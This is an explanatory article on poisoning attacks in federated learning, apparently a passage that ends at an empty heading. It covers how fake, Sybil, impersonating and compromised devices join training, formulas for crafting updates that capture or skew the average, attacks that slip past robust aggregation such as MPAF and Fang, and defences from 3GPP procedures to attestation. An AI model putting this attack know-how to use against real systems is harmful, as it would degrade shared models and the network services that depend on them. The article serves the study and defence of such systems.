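# Poisoning attacks by unauthorised and malicious devices in federated learning, and their effect on network resource allocation

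## What is federated learning, and how is it tied to network resources?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they were collected, on phones, sensors, base stations or the computers of separate organisations. Each participating device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a central server, which combines the updates into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards as one of the main intended uses. The best training data for a keyboard is what people type, which includes their passwords and private messages.

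Keeping the data on the device protects privacy. It also means the server must largely trust each update, and a device that sends a false one can spoil the model for everyone who uses it. When the devices are on a mobile network, the updates also need scarce radio capacity, and the network may use the finished model to help decide who gets that capacity.

### One training round

Training runs in rounds, and every round has the same four steps.

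1. The server picks some of the enrolled devices (at random, in the original method) and sends them the current global model.
2. Each chosen device trains that model on its own data. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce the error on the device's examples. This procedure is gradient descent.
3. The device uploads its update, which is either the new parameters or their difference from the ones it received.
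4. The server averages the updates, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

The averaging formula, known as federated averaging or FedAvg, gives more weight to devices with more data. If m devices take part, device k holds nₖ training examples, and its training ends at parameters wₖ, then the new global model is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose three devices hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their values for one parameter are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The server sets that parameter to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44, and calculates every other parameter the same way.

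Devices usually make many training steps between uploads because communication is the main constraint. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and to take part only while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. In their experiments, more training on each phone per round cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with uploading after every step.

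The server never receives the examples used to train wₖ. Even a small network for recognising handwritten digits in the same experiments has 199,210 parameters, and their values do not show which data produced them, or whether any data did. The server can test a model on its own examples, if it has suitable ones, but it cannot repeat the device's training and compare the results. The 2016 paper identifies devices that send corrupted updates as a practical problem but leaves it for others to solve.

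Some systems also hide each device's update from the server. Google's earlier production system did this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server obtain the combined result without reading the individual updates, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

In a poisoning attack, a participant sends updates meant to harm the shared model, either by making it worse in general or by making it fail on inputs the attacker chooses. The attacker can falsify the data on a device and let the device train on it as usual, or write the harmful update directly.

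Inference attacks, unlike poisoning attacks, try to extract private data, and they may leave the model unharmed. The attacker reads other participants' updates to learn about the data behind them. With a very simple language model that registers only which words occur, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a person typed. Secure aggregation guards against the reading of individual updates, but it also stops the server from examining them for poison.

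### Why honest updates differ

Data on real devices are almost always non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that their distribution differs from device to device. This makes false updates harder to spot, because honest updates also differ from one another. If every device's data were a random sample from one common pool, and therefore IID, honest updates would look roughly alike.

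Suppose two base stations jointly train a model to forecast the next hour's traffic. One is beside an office block, where traffic rises at nine on weekday mornings, falls after six and is close to zero on Sundays. The other is beside a stadium, where it idles for days and then serves tens of thousands of people for three hours on a Saturday. Both stations measure traffic correctly and follow the training procedure, but their updates move the shared parameters in different directions. If most of the server's earlier updates came from stations near offices, the stadium station's update looks like an error or an attack.

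*Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason why methods for detecting poisoned updates become less effective in wireless settings. Discarding every update that looks odd can also keep the model from learning about unusual but real conditions, such as match days at a stadium. *FedCGD* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two devices whose data are each far from the average can together represent the whole population better than one device close to it. Robust aggregation, the family of averaging rules designed to limit the influence of a few false updates, has to contend with this difficulty.

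### Training uses up network resources

Updates from phones and sensors travel by radio. A cellular network divides its spectrum into resource blocks, the smallest units of time and frequency that it assigns to a transmission; in 4G, and in the most basic 5G configuration, a block is 180 kilohertz wide. To use one, a device spends transmit power, and with it energy from its battery. How much data gets through depends on the width of the block and the quality of the signal:

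capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + SINR)

The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) is the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver divided by the combined strength of background noise and other transmissions. With a bandwidth of 180 kilohertz and an SINR of 15, the logarithm is 4 and the capacity is 720 kilobits per second. The small digit-recognition network, at 32 bits per parameter, is about 6.4 million bits, so a device holding one block continuously would need about 9 seconds to upload it. At the edge of the cell, where the SINR might be 1, the same upload would take about 35 seconds.

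Capacity grows more slowly than power. Doubling the power in the first case raises the SINR to 30 but the capacity by only about a quarter, so the device finishes the upload a little sooner but uses about 60% more energy.

In *Online Client Scheduling and Resource Allocation for Efficient Federated Edge Learning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate each device's time per round by adding the time it needs to download the model, train it and upload the result. The server waits for every device it has selected, so the slowest one determines the length of the round. A device can train faster by running its processor at a higher clock rate, but this uses more energy. In their energy model, doubling the rate halves the computing time but quadruples the computing energy.

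The network therefore has to ration its resources, and this determines which devices' updates are used. *A Joint Learning and Communications Framework for Federated Learning over Wireless Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem for a single base station with a limited number of resource blocks. Each selected device gets one block and must stay within limits on delay and energy. The base station discards any update that arrives with errors, without requesting it again, and averages the rest.

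They then derive a bound on how far the trained model stays from the best possible one. This bound grows with the number of examples on each device multiplied by the probability that its update goes missing, summed over all devices. That probability is 1 for a device the base station does not select, and equals the packet error rate for one it does. The base station can therefore choose devices and blocks to minimise this sum, which favours devices with plenty of data and a reliable channel. In simulation, this improved accuracy by up to 3.5% over picking devices and blocks at random. The scheme of Gao and colleagues, which also accounts for energy budgets and changing channel conditions, cut total training time by up to 50.1% compared with the alternatives they simulated.

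Both schemes assume honest devices. In the one by Gao and colleagues, the server bases its choice on figures that the devices themselves supply, among them the size of their datasets and the state of their channels. Selection also changes how much a given number of attackers matters. Suppose 10 of 100 enrolled devices are malicious and the network has room for 20 uploads in a round. Depending on which devices get the blocks, the attackers may account for none of the updates in the average or for half of them, although their share of the enrolled devices is 10% throughout. (In over-the-air aggregation, a separate design, the devices transmit at once on the same frequencies and the radio channel adds up their updates.)

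### The trained model hands out network resources

Network resource allocation can also depend on federated learning, when the devices train a model for managing the network. An operator can use a model's traffic forecast to decide how many resource blocks to reserve for an area, or which cells to switch off at night to save electricity. Other models divide capacity among network slices, which are virtual networks that share one set of equipment, each with its own guaranteed service.

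A poisoned model then causes harm when its forecasts are used to allocate network resources. If it forecasts too little traffic for the stadium, the operator leaves capacity switched off and the network is congested for the crowd. If it forecasts too much, the equipment wastes power on capacity that nobody uses. Either way, the harm falls on people who took no part in the training and may not know that it happened.

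Engineers who write mobile standards distinguish "network for AI" from "AI for network". *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) uses the first term for a network that supplies machine learning with bandwidth and service guarantees, with federated learning as one example. The second term covers models that improve how the network itself runs, including how it manages resources. One network can do both at once. For example, base stations might upload updates for a traffic model over links whose capacity the model will later help allocate. A poisoned model could then, in principle, affect which updates get through in later rounds.

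### What is in use in 2026

The federated systems in everyday use have little to do with running networks. Daly and colleagues report that Google has used the original technique for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, text selection and suggested replies on Android. Apple built a system that led to models for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. Other groups have built systems that train on records from several hospitals or banks.

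Google's keyboard has moved to a new design in which phones upload encrypted training data to protected server hardware, where the training happens. A malicious phone could still upload false data, but it would no longer produce the update itself. Most research on poisoning assumes the older design, in which devices compute and send their own updates.

3GPP, the international body that specifies 4G and 5G, now includes federated learning in its mobile network standards. According to a 3GPP change request, the specifications have included horizontal federated learning, in which participants hold the same kind of data about different users or areas, since Release 18. Release 19 added vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different kinds of data about the same users.

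ETSI's *Network Data Analytics signalling flows* (2026) sets out the current procedure for horizontal federated learning message by message, and it closely resembles the round described above. A server function selects clients and sets a maximum response time. The clients train on local data and report back, each with a measure of how well its local model performs. If a client is late, the server can extend the deadline, tell the client to skip the round, or aggregate what has arrived. The procedure does not specify an averaging formula.

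The participants here are network data analytics functions, software components in the operator's core network that collect data and make predictions. Customers' phones participate instead in the other direction, "network for AI". In a talk on the requirements for this direction, 3GPP (2024) listed support for choosing which devices join a federated task, managing the quality of their connections as a group, and letting authorised applications monitor network resources.

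Operators can be slow to switch on the functions that a specification says equipment makers may build. *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (2025), a survey of more than 70 articles on the analytics function, was still written to promote its adoption. The survey found that the available datasets had limited academic work to a narrow set of methods and uses.

The published evidence for federated models that allocate radio resources still comes from simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) reviews work in which separate parts of a radio network jointly learn to manage slices without exchanging their operating data, and treats it as groundwork for future 6G networks. *From Data to Deployment* (October 2026) covers a federated model that forecast traffic across several slices and needed less communication and computing. However, much of the federated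 and reinforcement learning it reviews was tested only in simulation or offline, and none of the federated evaluations reports sustained operation on live radio network equipment with devices uploading at their own pace. *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026) lists large trials with telecommunications providers among the remaining steps.

Few wireless federated systems are in operation, so few attacks on them have been recorded. As of 2023, Wan and colleagues knew of no widely reported case in which someone had used poisoned data or a poisoned model to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to inputs of the attacker's choosing, in such a system. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence about how hard an attack would be.

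## How does an unauthorised or malicious device get into the training?

To poison a federated model, an attacker needs at least one participant whose updates are included in the average. The attacker can invent a device in software, enrol one device under many identities, impersonate a legitimate device, or take control of one. Invented, duplicated and impersonating devices are all unauthorised, so a strict enough check at enrolment could keep them out. A device that an attacker has taken over is compromised rather than unauthorised, and it still passes the check because it is the real device with its real credentials.

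These routes also differ in what the attacker can see. Every selected participant receives the current global model, so even an invented device can follow how the model changes from round to round. But it has no real training data, so it cannot easily work out what an honest update would look like. This matters when the server uses robust aggregation, because an update that resembles the honest ones is more likely to be accepted.

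Under plain federated averaging, a single device can wreck the model by sending a large enough update. Robust aggregation limits how far each update can shift the average, so the attacker needs to control more devices.

### Fake devices

A fake device is a program that follows the training protocol without running on a real phone or sensor. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes how an attacker can make one cheaply with a free Android emulator, software that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. One computer can run several emulators, and each looks like a separate phone to the server. The attacker fully controls them all and has no security software to bypass.

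How easily an attacker can add fake devices depends on who is allowed to enrol. Mozaffari and colleagues do not expect large numbers of them to join the training for Google's keyboard or Apple's Siri, which have defences against fake accounts and botnets (networks of hijacked devices). They consider the risk greater for applications that rely on third-party federated learning software, and for models that learn from the users of social networks, where fake accounts are common.

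A fake device has no data of its own, so it makes up its updates instead of training a model to produce them. One such attack, MPAF, needs only the global models that the server sends out.

### One device with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one device joins the training under several identities. The term often also covers emulated phones, but the attacker may just as well have a single real device with a real radio.

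*Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021) simulates such an attack on the roads of downtown Toronto. Vehicles jointly train a model that forecasts the average speed on a stretch of road, and a roadside unit, a small radio station beside the road, acts as the server. In each round, the unit uses every vehicle on the stretch if there are ten or fewer, and otherwise picks ten at random.

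The researchers first tested one malicious vehicle with a single identity, which kept driving through the area and sending random parameters. It raised the forecast error by about 0.115 km/h in light traffic, but by only 0.025 km/h in dense traffic, because the unit often picked other vehicles. When the vehicle answered the unit's call under many identities, the increases roughly doubled, to about 0.22 km/h in light traffic and 0.045 km/h in dense traffic.

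Extra identities help an attacker get into the training in dense traffic. Suppose 40 honest vehicles and one attacker compete for ten places in each round. With one identity, the attacker gets a place in about 24% of rounds. With ten identities, it gets at least one place in about 92% of rounds and supplies an average of two of the ten updates.

The errors in the Toronto simulation are tiny compared with speeds of up to 80 km/h, and none would mislead a traffic manager. But the malicious vehicle sent random numbers, whereas a more careful attacker would have designed the updates to do damage. The roadside unit used plain federated averaging, so the results do not show how well the attack would work against a robust aggregation rule.

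The attacker must forge credentials for each extra identity or steal them from other vehicles. Al Mallah and colleagues note that the number of identities should not exceed the traffic that the lane could carry, or an intrusion detector might raise an alarm. Privacy rules keep personal information out of vehicles' safety messages so that nobody can trace the driver, which also makes it harder to tell that two identities belong to one car.

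### Impersonating a legitimate device

An impersonator uses a real device's identity without controlling the device. In the version Al Mallah and colleagues describe, the attacker intercepts messages between vehicles and the network, looks for one that contains authentication information, and reuses that information.

Eavesdropping lets an attacker impersonate a device only if the protocol sends something reusable. Many systems instead have the device prove that it holds a secret key without transmitting the key. The attacker then has to extract the key from the device or get one from whoever issues the keys, which is much more work than eavesdropping.

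A successful impersonator receives the global model, as a fake device does, and inherits any good record the server has kept for the victim, but it does not get the victim's data. It also risks exposure if the real device reports in the same round, since the server would then have two updates under the same identity.

### Taking over a legitimate device

An attacker can compromise a device by infecting it with malware, tricking its owner into handing over access, or buying access from a botnet operator. The attacker then has the device's credentials and data, and can compute the update the device would have sent and alter it before sending it. Compromising many devices is difficult because they belong to different people, are in different places, and have different protections.

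Mozaffari and colleagues compare the cost of using fake and compromised devices. They assume that an attacker can buy control of hijacked traffic cameras or Wi-Fi routers for $1 each, and that one in a hundred runs the application that takes part in the training. An attacker must then buy 10,000 devices for $10,000 to get 100 compromised participants, but only 100 devices for $100 to get 100 fake ones, because any device will do.

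A proposed hybrid attack uses both compromised and fake devices. The attacker compromises a few participants, copies their data and trains an image generator on it. The generator produces synthetic examples for a large number of fake devices. The attacker uses these examples to estimate what honest updates look like and to design harmful ones that the server's aggregation rule will accept.

The comparison of the attacks used a standard image-recognition task with ten classes, with the training images spread unevenly over 1,000 legitimate devices. In each round, the server picked 25 participants at random and took the median of their values for each parameter, which limits the influence of extreme values. The table gives the model's best accuracy when 20% of all participants were malicious.

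| Malicious participants | Cost to the attacker | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 compromised, 247 fake | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would score 10%. One compromised device was enough to bring the model close to that level, for the same money as fake devices alone. The compromised device's data had no examples of three of the ten classes and only one picture of an aeroplane.

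How much attackers gained from real data depended on the aggregation rule. With 10% malicious participants, compromised devices lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points more than fake ones did under the median rule. Under a rule that caps the size of each update, the difference was 11 points, and the compromised devices cost about 90 times as much.

The table probably overstates how much the stolen data help an attacker, because the fake devices also used a cruder attack that isn't designed to evade the aggregation rule. Mozaffari and colleagues acknowledge that good public data could replace the stolen data. An attacker with such data could run the stronger attack without compromising any devices.

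The prices are assumptions too. A compromised device costs 100 times as much as a fake one only because the researchers assume that 1% of hijacked devices run the right application. If half did, the 200 compromised devices would cost $400. Those 200 are also 20% of the 1,000 devices, far above the share of less than 1% that the same paper gives as typical for research on compromised devices.

A malicious participant on a radio link may not need stolen data. Wan and colleagues warn that, because radio is a broadcast medium, the participant can overhear other devices' updates and use them to build one that passes for honest. Encrypting the updates would prevent this unless the attacker had the keys to read them.

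### Can a fake base station take part?

"Fake base station" can mean two very different things. In the better-known attack, someone imitates a cell to deceive phones, transmitting a strong signal with a real operator's identifiers so that nearby phones try to connect. Police forces and criminals have long used such equipment to identify the phones in an area and, on older networks, to listen to calls. In 4G and 5G, the network must prove its identity to the phone, so an impostor cannot complete a normal connection, but phones exchange some messages before that proof. 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026) includes guidance on detecting false base stations from the measurement reports that phones send to the network.

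A false cell can interfere with federated learning among phones without being a participant. It can keep phones from uploading, and phones that train on their own signal measurements might record it as a real cell. But it cannot rewrite an update that a phone has encrypted for the server.

The other meaning is a false base station that joins the operator's own training and sends updates. To do this, the attacker needs a connection to the core network and the credentials required of its equipment, and a strong transmitter provides neither. The attacker might get them by tampering with a small cell in a home or office, or with help from an insider, but the result would be closer to a compromised base station than to a false one.

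In 3GPP's horizontal federated learning, the participants are the core network's analytics functions, so a false base station could affect the model only through the data those functions collect.

In the work of Mozaffari and colleagues and of Al Mallah and colleagues, the attackers are phones, cameras, routers and vehicles, and the server is honest. Neither group assumes a fake base station of either kind. A simulation that includes a fake base station's updates in the average assumes that the attacker is already part of the operator's training. Its results can show how much damage the attacker does once admitted, but they are not evidence that getting admitted is easy.

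### Who may join an operator's own training?

3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) describes the risks of analytics functions forming a federated learning group without proper authorisation. An unauthorised client could harm the model, and could also obtain the model and sensitive training data. A group that isn't authorised to use a client could also use up the client's resources or infer details of its data from the updates it sends.

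The 3GPP specification deals with this through the network repository function, which keeps a directory of the core network's functions and issues access tokens. The procedure for horizontal federated learning is as follows.

1. Each prospective client registers its vendor and the kinds of analytics it can help to train. For each kind, it lists the vendors it may work with. The server registers its own vendor and its role.
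2. The server searches the directory for suitable clients and requests a token.
3. The directory checks that the server's vendor is on the client's list for the analytics in question. If it is, the directory issues the token.
4. The server sends the token to the client with its request. The client verifies the token and accepts, and the training can begin.

The token shows the client that the server is authorised to request its help. The client doesn't need a token because 3GPP treats its authorisation as implicit, since it can join only if the server selects it. Keeping malicious clients out therefore depends on controlling who gets into the directory and on which clients the server selects. The specification also requires every core function to support encrypted connections in which each side authenticates the other. An outsider would have to forge a registration and hold valid credentials,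 so it may be easier to take over a function that is already registered and has credentials.

Vertical federated learning also lets application functions take part, as well as analytics functions, and some application functions are outside the operator's network. An external application joins as a client through a gateway called the network exposure function, which registers the application in the directory and checks the server's token before passing on the request. The application then decides, under its local policy, whether to accept. The operator therefore also depends on the outside company's security, since an intruder in that company's systems could send updates through an approved channel.

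### Checks on phones and other devices

When a phone joins a mobile network, it proves that it holds a secret key stored on its SIM and known to its home operator. The network sends a random challenge, and the phone uses the key to compute the answer. An attacker who wanted 250 fake phones on the network would therefore need 250 working subscriptions.

The server that trains a keyboard model is usually outside the mobile network and receives updates over the internet. An emulator can reach it through any broadband line, without a SIM. Subscriber authentication protects this kind of training only if the server links each enrolled device to a mobile subscription.

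3GPP's *5.46.2 Member UE selection assistance functionality for application operation* describes an optional network service that helps an application select phones for tasks such as federated learning, using inputs from the application. Selecting a phone this way does not establish that the updates it later sends are trustworthy.

Another approach is to recognise the transmitter. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, note that security methods based on the physical properties of radio signals can complement cryptography and can also address active attacks such as impersonation. Radio fingerprinting is one such method. No two transmitters are exactly alike, even from the same production line. A transmitter may run slightly off its nominal frequency or distort strong signals in its own way. A receiver can record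 these imperfections when a device enrols and check later transmissions against them.

A stolen key would then be of less use in another device, and ten identities that share one radio would share one fingerprint, so the method suits the case of the vehicle with many identities. The match is never exact, because temperature, ageing and the surroundings all alter the received signal. A stricter threshold for a match therefore keeps out more impostors but also rejects more honest devices. The method also works only for a receiver that picks up the device's own signal, such as a roadside unit, and not for a distant server that receives only data packets.

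In device attestation, a protected chip in the device measures the running software and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer. The server verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the versions it trusts. An ordinary emulator fails because it has no such key, and a phone with a modified operating system should also fail.

Attestation makes it harder to write a false update directly, since the attacker would have to alter the training program without changing the measurement. It protects less against data poisoning, because an unmodified program on a genuine camera will train correctly on whatever is in front of the lens, including a picture that someone has placed there. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in approved software after it has been measured.

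### Checks after admission

All of these checks can go out of date, because an attacker may take over a device the day after it enrols. A "zero trust" system verifies a device again at each request, even if the device has passed an earlier check or is already inside the network, and gives it only the access it needs. A federated learning server could, for example, require fresh attestation in every round and drop a device whose behaviour changes. Each repeated check takes time and some radio capacity, which matters for devices that already struggle to upload their updates before the deadline.

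In its 2023 study, 3GPP points out that core network functions communicate because they have authenticated one another. That trust no longer holds if one of them has a faulty configuration or corrupted data, so 3GPP calls for a way to detect abnormal behaviour from data that the functions supply. Examples of such behaviour include failed attempts to use a service without permission, unusually heavy use of computing resources, and floods of compromised messages. A client that submits one false update per round, on time and in the correct format, would show none of these signs.

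Authentication can keep unauthorised devices out, but an authenticated device can still send false updates. A compromised phone still has the right SIM and radio fingerprint, and an owner who wants to harm the model does not need to break into the phone. The aggregation rule therefore needs its own defence against false updates, however strict the admission controls are.

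## How do poisoned updates corrupt the global model?

If the server takes a plain average, one malicious device is enough to set the global model to any values the attacker chooses. Suppose m devices send updates that count equally, and the honest updates add up to S. An attacker who wants the average to equal t sends

x = m × t − S

because (x + S) / m = t. The same calculation works for every parameter, so the attacker can choose the entire model. Honest devices cannot outvote the attacker, however many there are. A larger m only means that the attacker has to send larger numbers.

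Federated averaging makes the global model easier to corrupt, because it weights each device's update by how much data the device reports, and the server cannot check those figures. Suppose the honest devices hold 1,000 examples in total, and their weighted average for one parameter is 0.44. An attacker who controls one additional device wants the average to be −1. The device must send −145 if it reports 10 examples, but only −2.44 if it reports 1,000, a value that looks much less odd.

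The attacker will rarely know S exactly, but an estimate will do, since any error in it reaches the average divided by m. Late in training, honest devices change the model very little, so each sends back roughly the global model w that it received. S is then about (m − 1) × w, and the attacker should send about

x = w + m × (t − w)

The attacker takes the step from the current global model to the one it wants and multiplies it by the number of devices. It needs only the global model and this number.

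An attack like this is easy to notice because a server with test data would detect the collapse in accuracy, and it could then restore an earlier version of the model. Updates from the honest devices also start to repair the model in the next round, so the attacker has to repeat the attack or launch it near the end of training. Much of the research on poisoning is therefore about attacks that are harder to notice.

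### General degradation and backdoors

An attacker may want the model to make more errors on all inputs (general degradation) or only on inputs of a certain kind. A backdoor is an extreme case of the second goal. The model gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, and otherwise works normally. In a traffic forecasting model, the trigger might be an unusual sequence of readings that makes the forecast drop to almost zero.

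Any test of the model reveals general degradation, but a backdoor shows up only if the test examples contain the trigger. None of the experiments described below measures backdoors, so their results can't be used to judge how hard it is to plant one.

### False training data

An attacker who can only change the data on a device does not need to know the model or the aggregation rule. In label flipping, the attacker relabels examples of one class as another and lets the device train as usual. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* using 50 devices with IID data. Five devices trained in each round.

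In one experiment, the malicious devices relabelled every dog as a cat in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Without the attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs in the test set. This fell by 8 percentage points when 10% of the devices were malicious, and by 25 points when 20% were. With 40% malicious devices, the model recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy only fell from 78.3% to 74.4%, because a tenth of the test images were dogs. A server that monitored only overall accuracy might miss the attack. Testing each class separately would reveal it, since the attack affects all images of dogs, not only those with a trigger.

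The model could still recover if the attackers stopped early in training. They did the most damage when they were often available and took part in the later rounds.

Flipped labels also make the resulting updates stand out. Tolpegin and colleagues separated them clearly from those from honest devices by reducing each update to a few dimensions. In later work on data poisoning, researchers have tried to make the false data look real.

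Reinforcement learning has no labels for an attacker to flip. The model learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to increase future rewards. An operator might train a model this way to decide when a cell can go to sleep. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who falsifies the rewards on a few devices. Such an attacker could buy a participating device and feed false signals to its sensors.

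The attacker does not know how the environment works and learns about it only from its own devices. A budget limits how far its false observations may differ from the true ones. Within that budget, it looks for rewards that will make the shared model perform worse. Many reinforcement learning methods use a second model, the critic, to estimate how well the policy is doing. If devices share their critics, the attacker trains one critic to send to the server and keeps another for its own use.

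Ma and colleagues found that a few malicious devices could make the shared policy perform worse in simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. None of the tasks involved managing a network.

### Pulling the model towards a bad one

Fake devices have no data to falsify, but they do receive the global model. In the attack that Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, proposed, the attacker picks a base model w′ that performs badly, for example one with random parameters. In round t, every fake device sends the update

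g = λ × (w′ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the current global model and λ is a large number, one million in most of the experiments. Here g is the change to the model and not its new parameters. The formula resembles the one for capturing the average, with λ in place of the number of devices. The attacker does not need to know that number, the aggregation rule, or anything about the honest devices.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 honest devices on three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, recognising items of clothing, and classifying customers by their purchases. Under plain averaging, ten fake devices were enough to reduce the model to random guessing on all three.

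They also tested the trimmed mean, a form of robust aggregation. For each parameter, the server sorts the values it receives, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest. They set k to the exact number of fake devices, which favoured the server. Even so, 100 fake devices cut accuracy on the purchase data by 32%, and 250 cut it by 49%.

Fake devices do damage here even if the server discards every value they send. Suppose the honest values for a parameter are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and one fake device sends 1,000. With k = 1, the server discards the 1,000, but it also discards the lowest value, 1. The remaining values average 6, compared with 5.5 for all ten honest values. The result would be the same if the fake device sent a million. This may be why accuracy hardly changed in the experiments once λ was above about 1.

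Each shift is small, but the fake devices all push towards the same base model in every round. Cao and Gong compared this with two simpler attacks, in which fake devices sent random noise or tried to reverse the model's latest change. Neither cut accuracy by more than 4% in the same test with 100 fake devices. Cao and Gong suspect that the updates in these attacks cancel out because their direction changes from round to round.

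Capping the size of each update helped only partly. On the clothing images, the model reached 85% accuracy with no attack and no cap. Under attack, its highest accuracy was 68%, with the trimmed mean and the best cap. A tighter cap limited the fake updates further, but it also shrank the honest ones and made the model worse.

Cao and Gong's paper was partly a reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who had argued in the same year that large deployments are safe enough even with plain averaging. They reasoned that an attacker might be able to compromise only 0.01% of the devices, that the server would rarely pick any of these, and that honest training would soon repair the damage. Cao and Gong answer that an attacker with fake devices can reach a much larger share, and that even one compromised device can ruin the model if the server picks it near the end of training.

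The point about the final rounds is mathematically correct, but a server can refuse to release a model that fails its tests. The argument about fake devices is more serious where such devices can enrol easily. Cao and Gong also suggest using a base model that contains a backdoor, which the global model might acquire, but they leave this for future work.

### The trade-off between damage and stealth

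A large poisoned update does more damage in one round than a small one, but it is easier to detect. Small poisoned updates can look like honest ones, but the attacker has to send them over many rounds, during which updates from honest devices keep correcting the model.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects balance. Let a be the attacker share, and let d be the furthest that a false update can be from the honest ones without the server rejecting it. In each round, the attackers push the model off course by a × d. Suppose honest training removes a fraction c of the accumulated error in each round. The error then grows until the push and the repair are equal, at

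error = a × d / c

With a = 10%, d = 1 and c = 5%, a single round adds 0.1, but the error eventually levels off at 2, getting halfway there in about 14 rounds. If the attackers instead pushed forwards or backwards at random in each round, the typical error would be only about 0.3. If they made one large push and stopped, its effect would shrink by 5% a round, so an early push would matter much less than a late one. Real training is less regular than this, but the calculation agrees with Tolpegin and colleagues' findings on timing and with Cao and Gong's explanation of why a constant direction helps.

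To use the whole distance d, the attacker has to know where the limit is. An attack that Fang and colleagues published in 2020 assumes that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and can see the honest updates computed on all the compromised devices. The attacker starts from an honest update and moves it in a harmful direction as far as the rule allows. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) compared this attack with several others on handwritten digits, with 20% malicious devices. Against the trimmed mean, the Fang attack lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points and MPAF by about 6.

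A more recent attack relies mainly on slow build-up. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues describe each defence as a boundary around the updates it trusts. Some defences discard everything outside the boundary, while others give suspicious updates less weight. The attacker uses the latest global update to estimate the centre of the honest updates, then looks for an update that points in nearly the same direction as the centre but is at least a minimum distance from it.

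Each of these updates is acceptable on its own, but over many rounds they shift the centre, and the trusted region moves with it. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the working devices, because an attacker with more could easily manipulate the model anyway.

### Updates built from overheard ones

An attacker who can read the honest updates does not have to guess what an acceptable one looks like. In *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, Li, Zheng and colleagues simulated a malicious device that overhears its neighbours' uploads and builds its own update from them, without any training data. The device tries to raise the global model's error as much as possible while keeping its update within a set distance of the global model.

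The attack has three stages.

1. The attacker measures how similar each pair of overheard updates is. It represents the result as a graph, in which each update is a point and the links between points record the similarities.
2. A graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and then reconstructs it, produces an altered version of this graph. The attacker trains it to increase the error of the global model.
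3. The attacker separates the honest updates into their pattern of similarities and the remaining features. It combines the genuine features with the altered pattern to make the false update.

The main experiment had five honest devices and one attacker, or 17% of the total. All six trained support vector machines, a simple classifier. Over 100 rounds, the global model's accuracy stayed around 82% on handwritten digits, 81% on clothing and 25% on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

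It is hard to tell from these figures how much damage the attack did. Li and colleagues report that accuracy reached 96% without an attack, but do not say which images they used. A simple classifier does poorly on CIFAR-10 even when every device is honest, so the attack cannot account for all of the missing 75%.

Accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower, depending on the images, when the attacker could overhear 25 devices instead of 3. In another experiment, accuracy gradually recovered as the number of honest devices grew from 5 to 25 while the number of attackers stayed at two.

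The false updates were closer to the global model than the honest ones, so a server that rejected only distant updates would have accepted them. But Li and colleagues did not test the attack against a robust aggregation rule, and an update that is always unusually close might also look suspicious. Keeping the false update close also limits the harm it can do in any one round. If six devices count equally, a false update at distance d from the global model can move the average by at most d/6 compared with sending the global model back unchanged.

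The attack also assumes that the attacker can read the devices' encrypted updates. Li and colleagues support this assumption by citing research on breaking the encryption that protects internet connections. One cited method relies on an obsolete version of the protocol, so it does not show that an eavesdropper could read uploads from an up-to-date system. The malicious device must also overhear the uploads, train its autoencoder and send its own update before the round ends. The experiment ran on one workstation, and radio played little other part in it.

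*Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, a 2025 follow-up by Li, Hu and colleagues, uses a variational graph autoencoder, a related kind of network. In a simulation with five honest and two malicious devices, accuracy fluctuated between 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10, and between 50% and 80% on the clothing images. The paper gives no results without the attack, so the size of the damage is unknown.

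### Attackers that do not communicate

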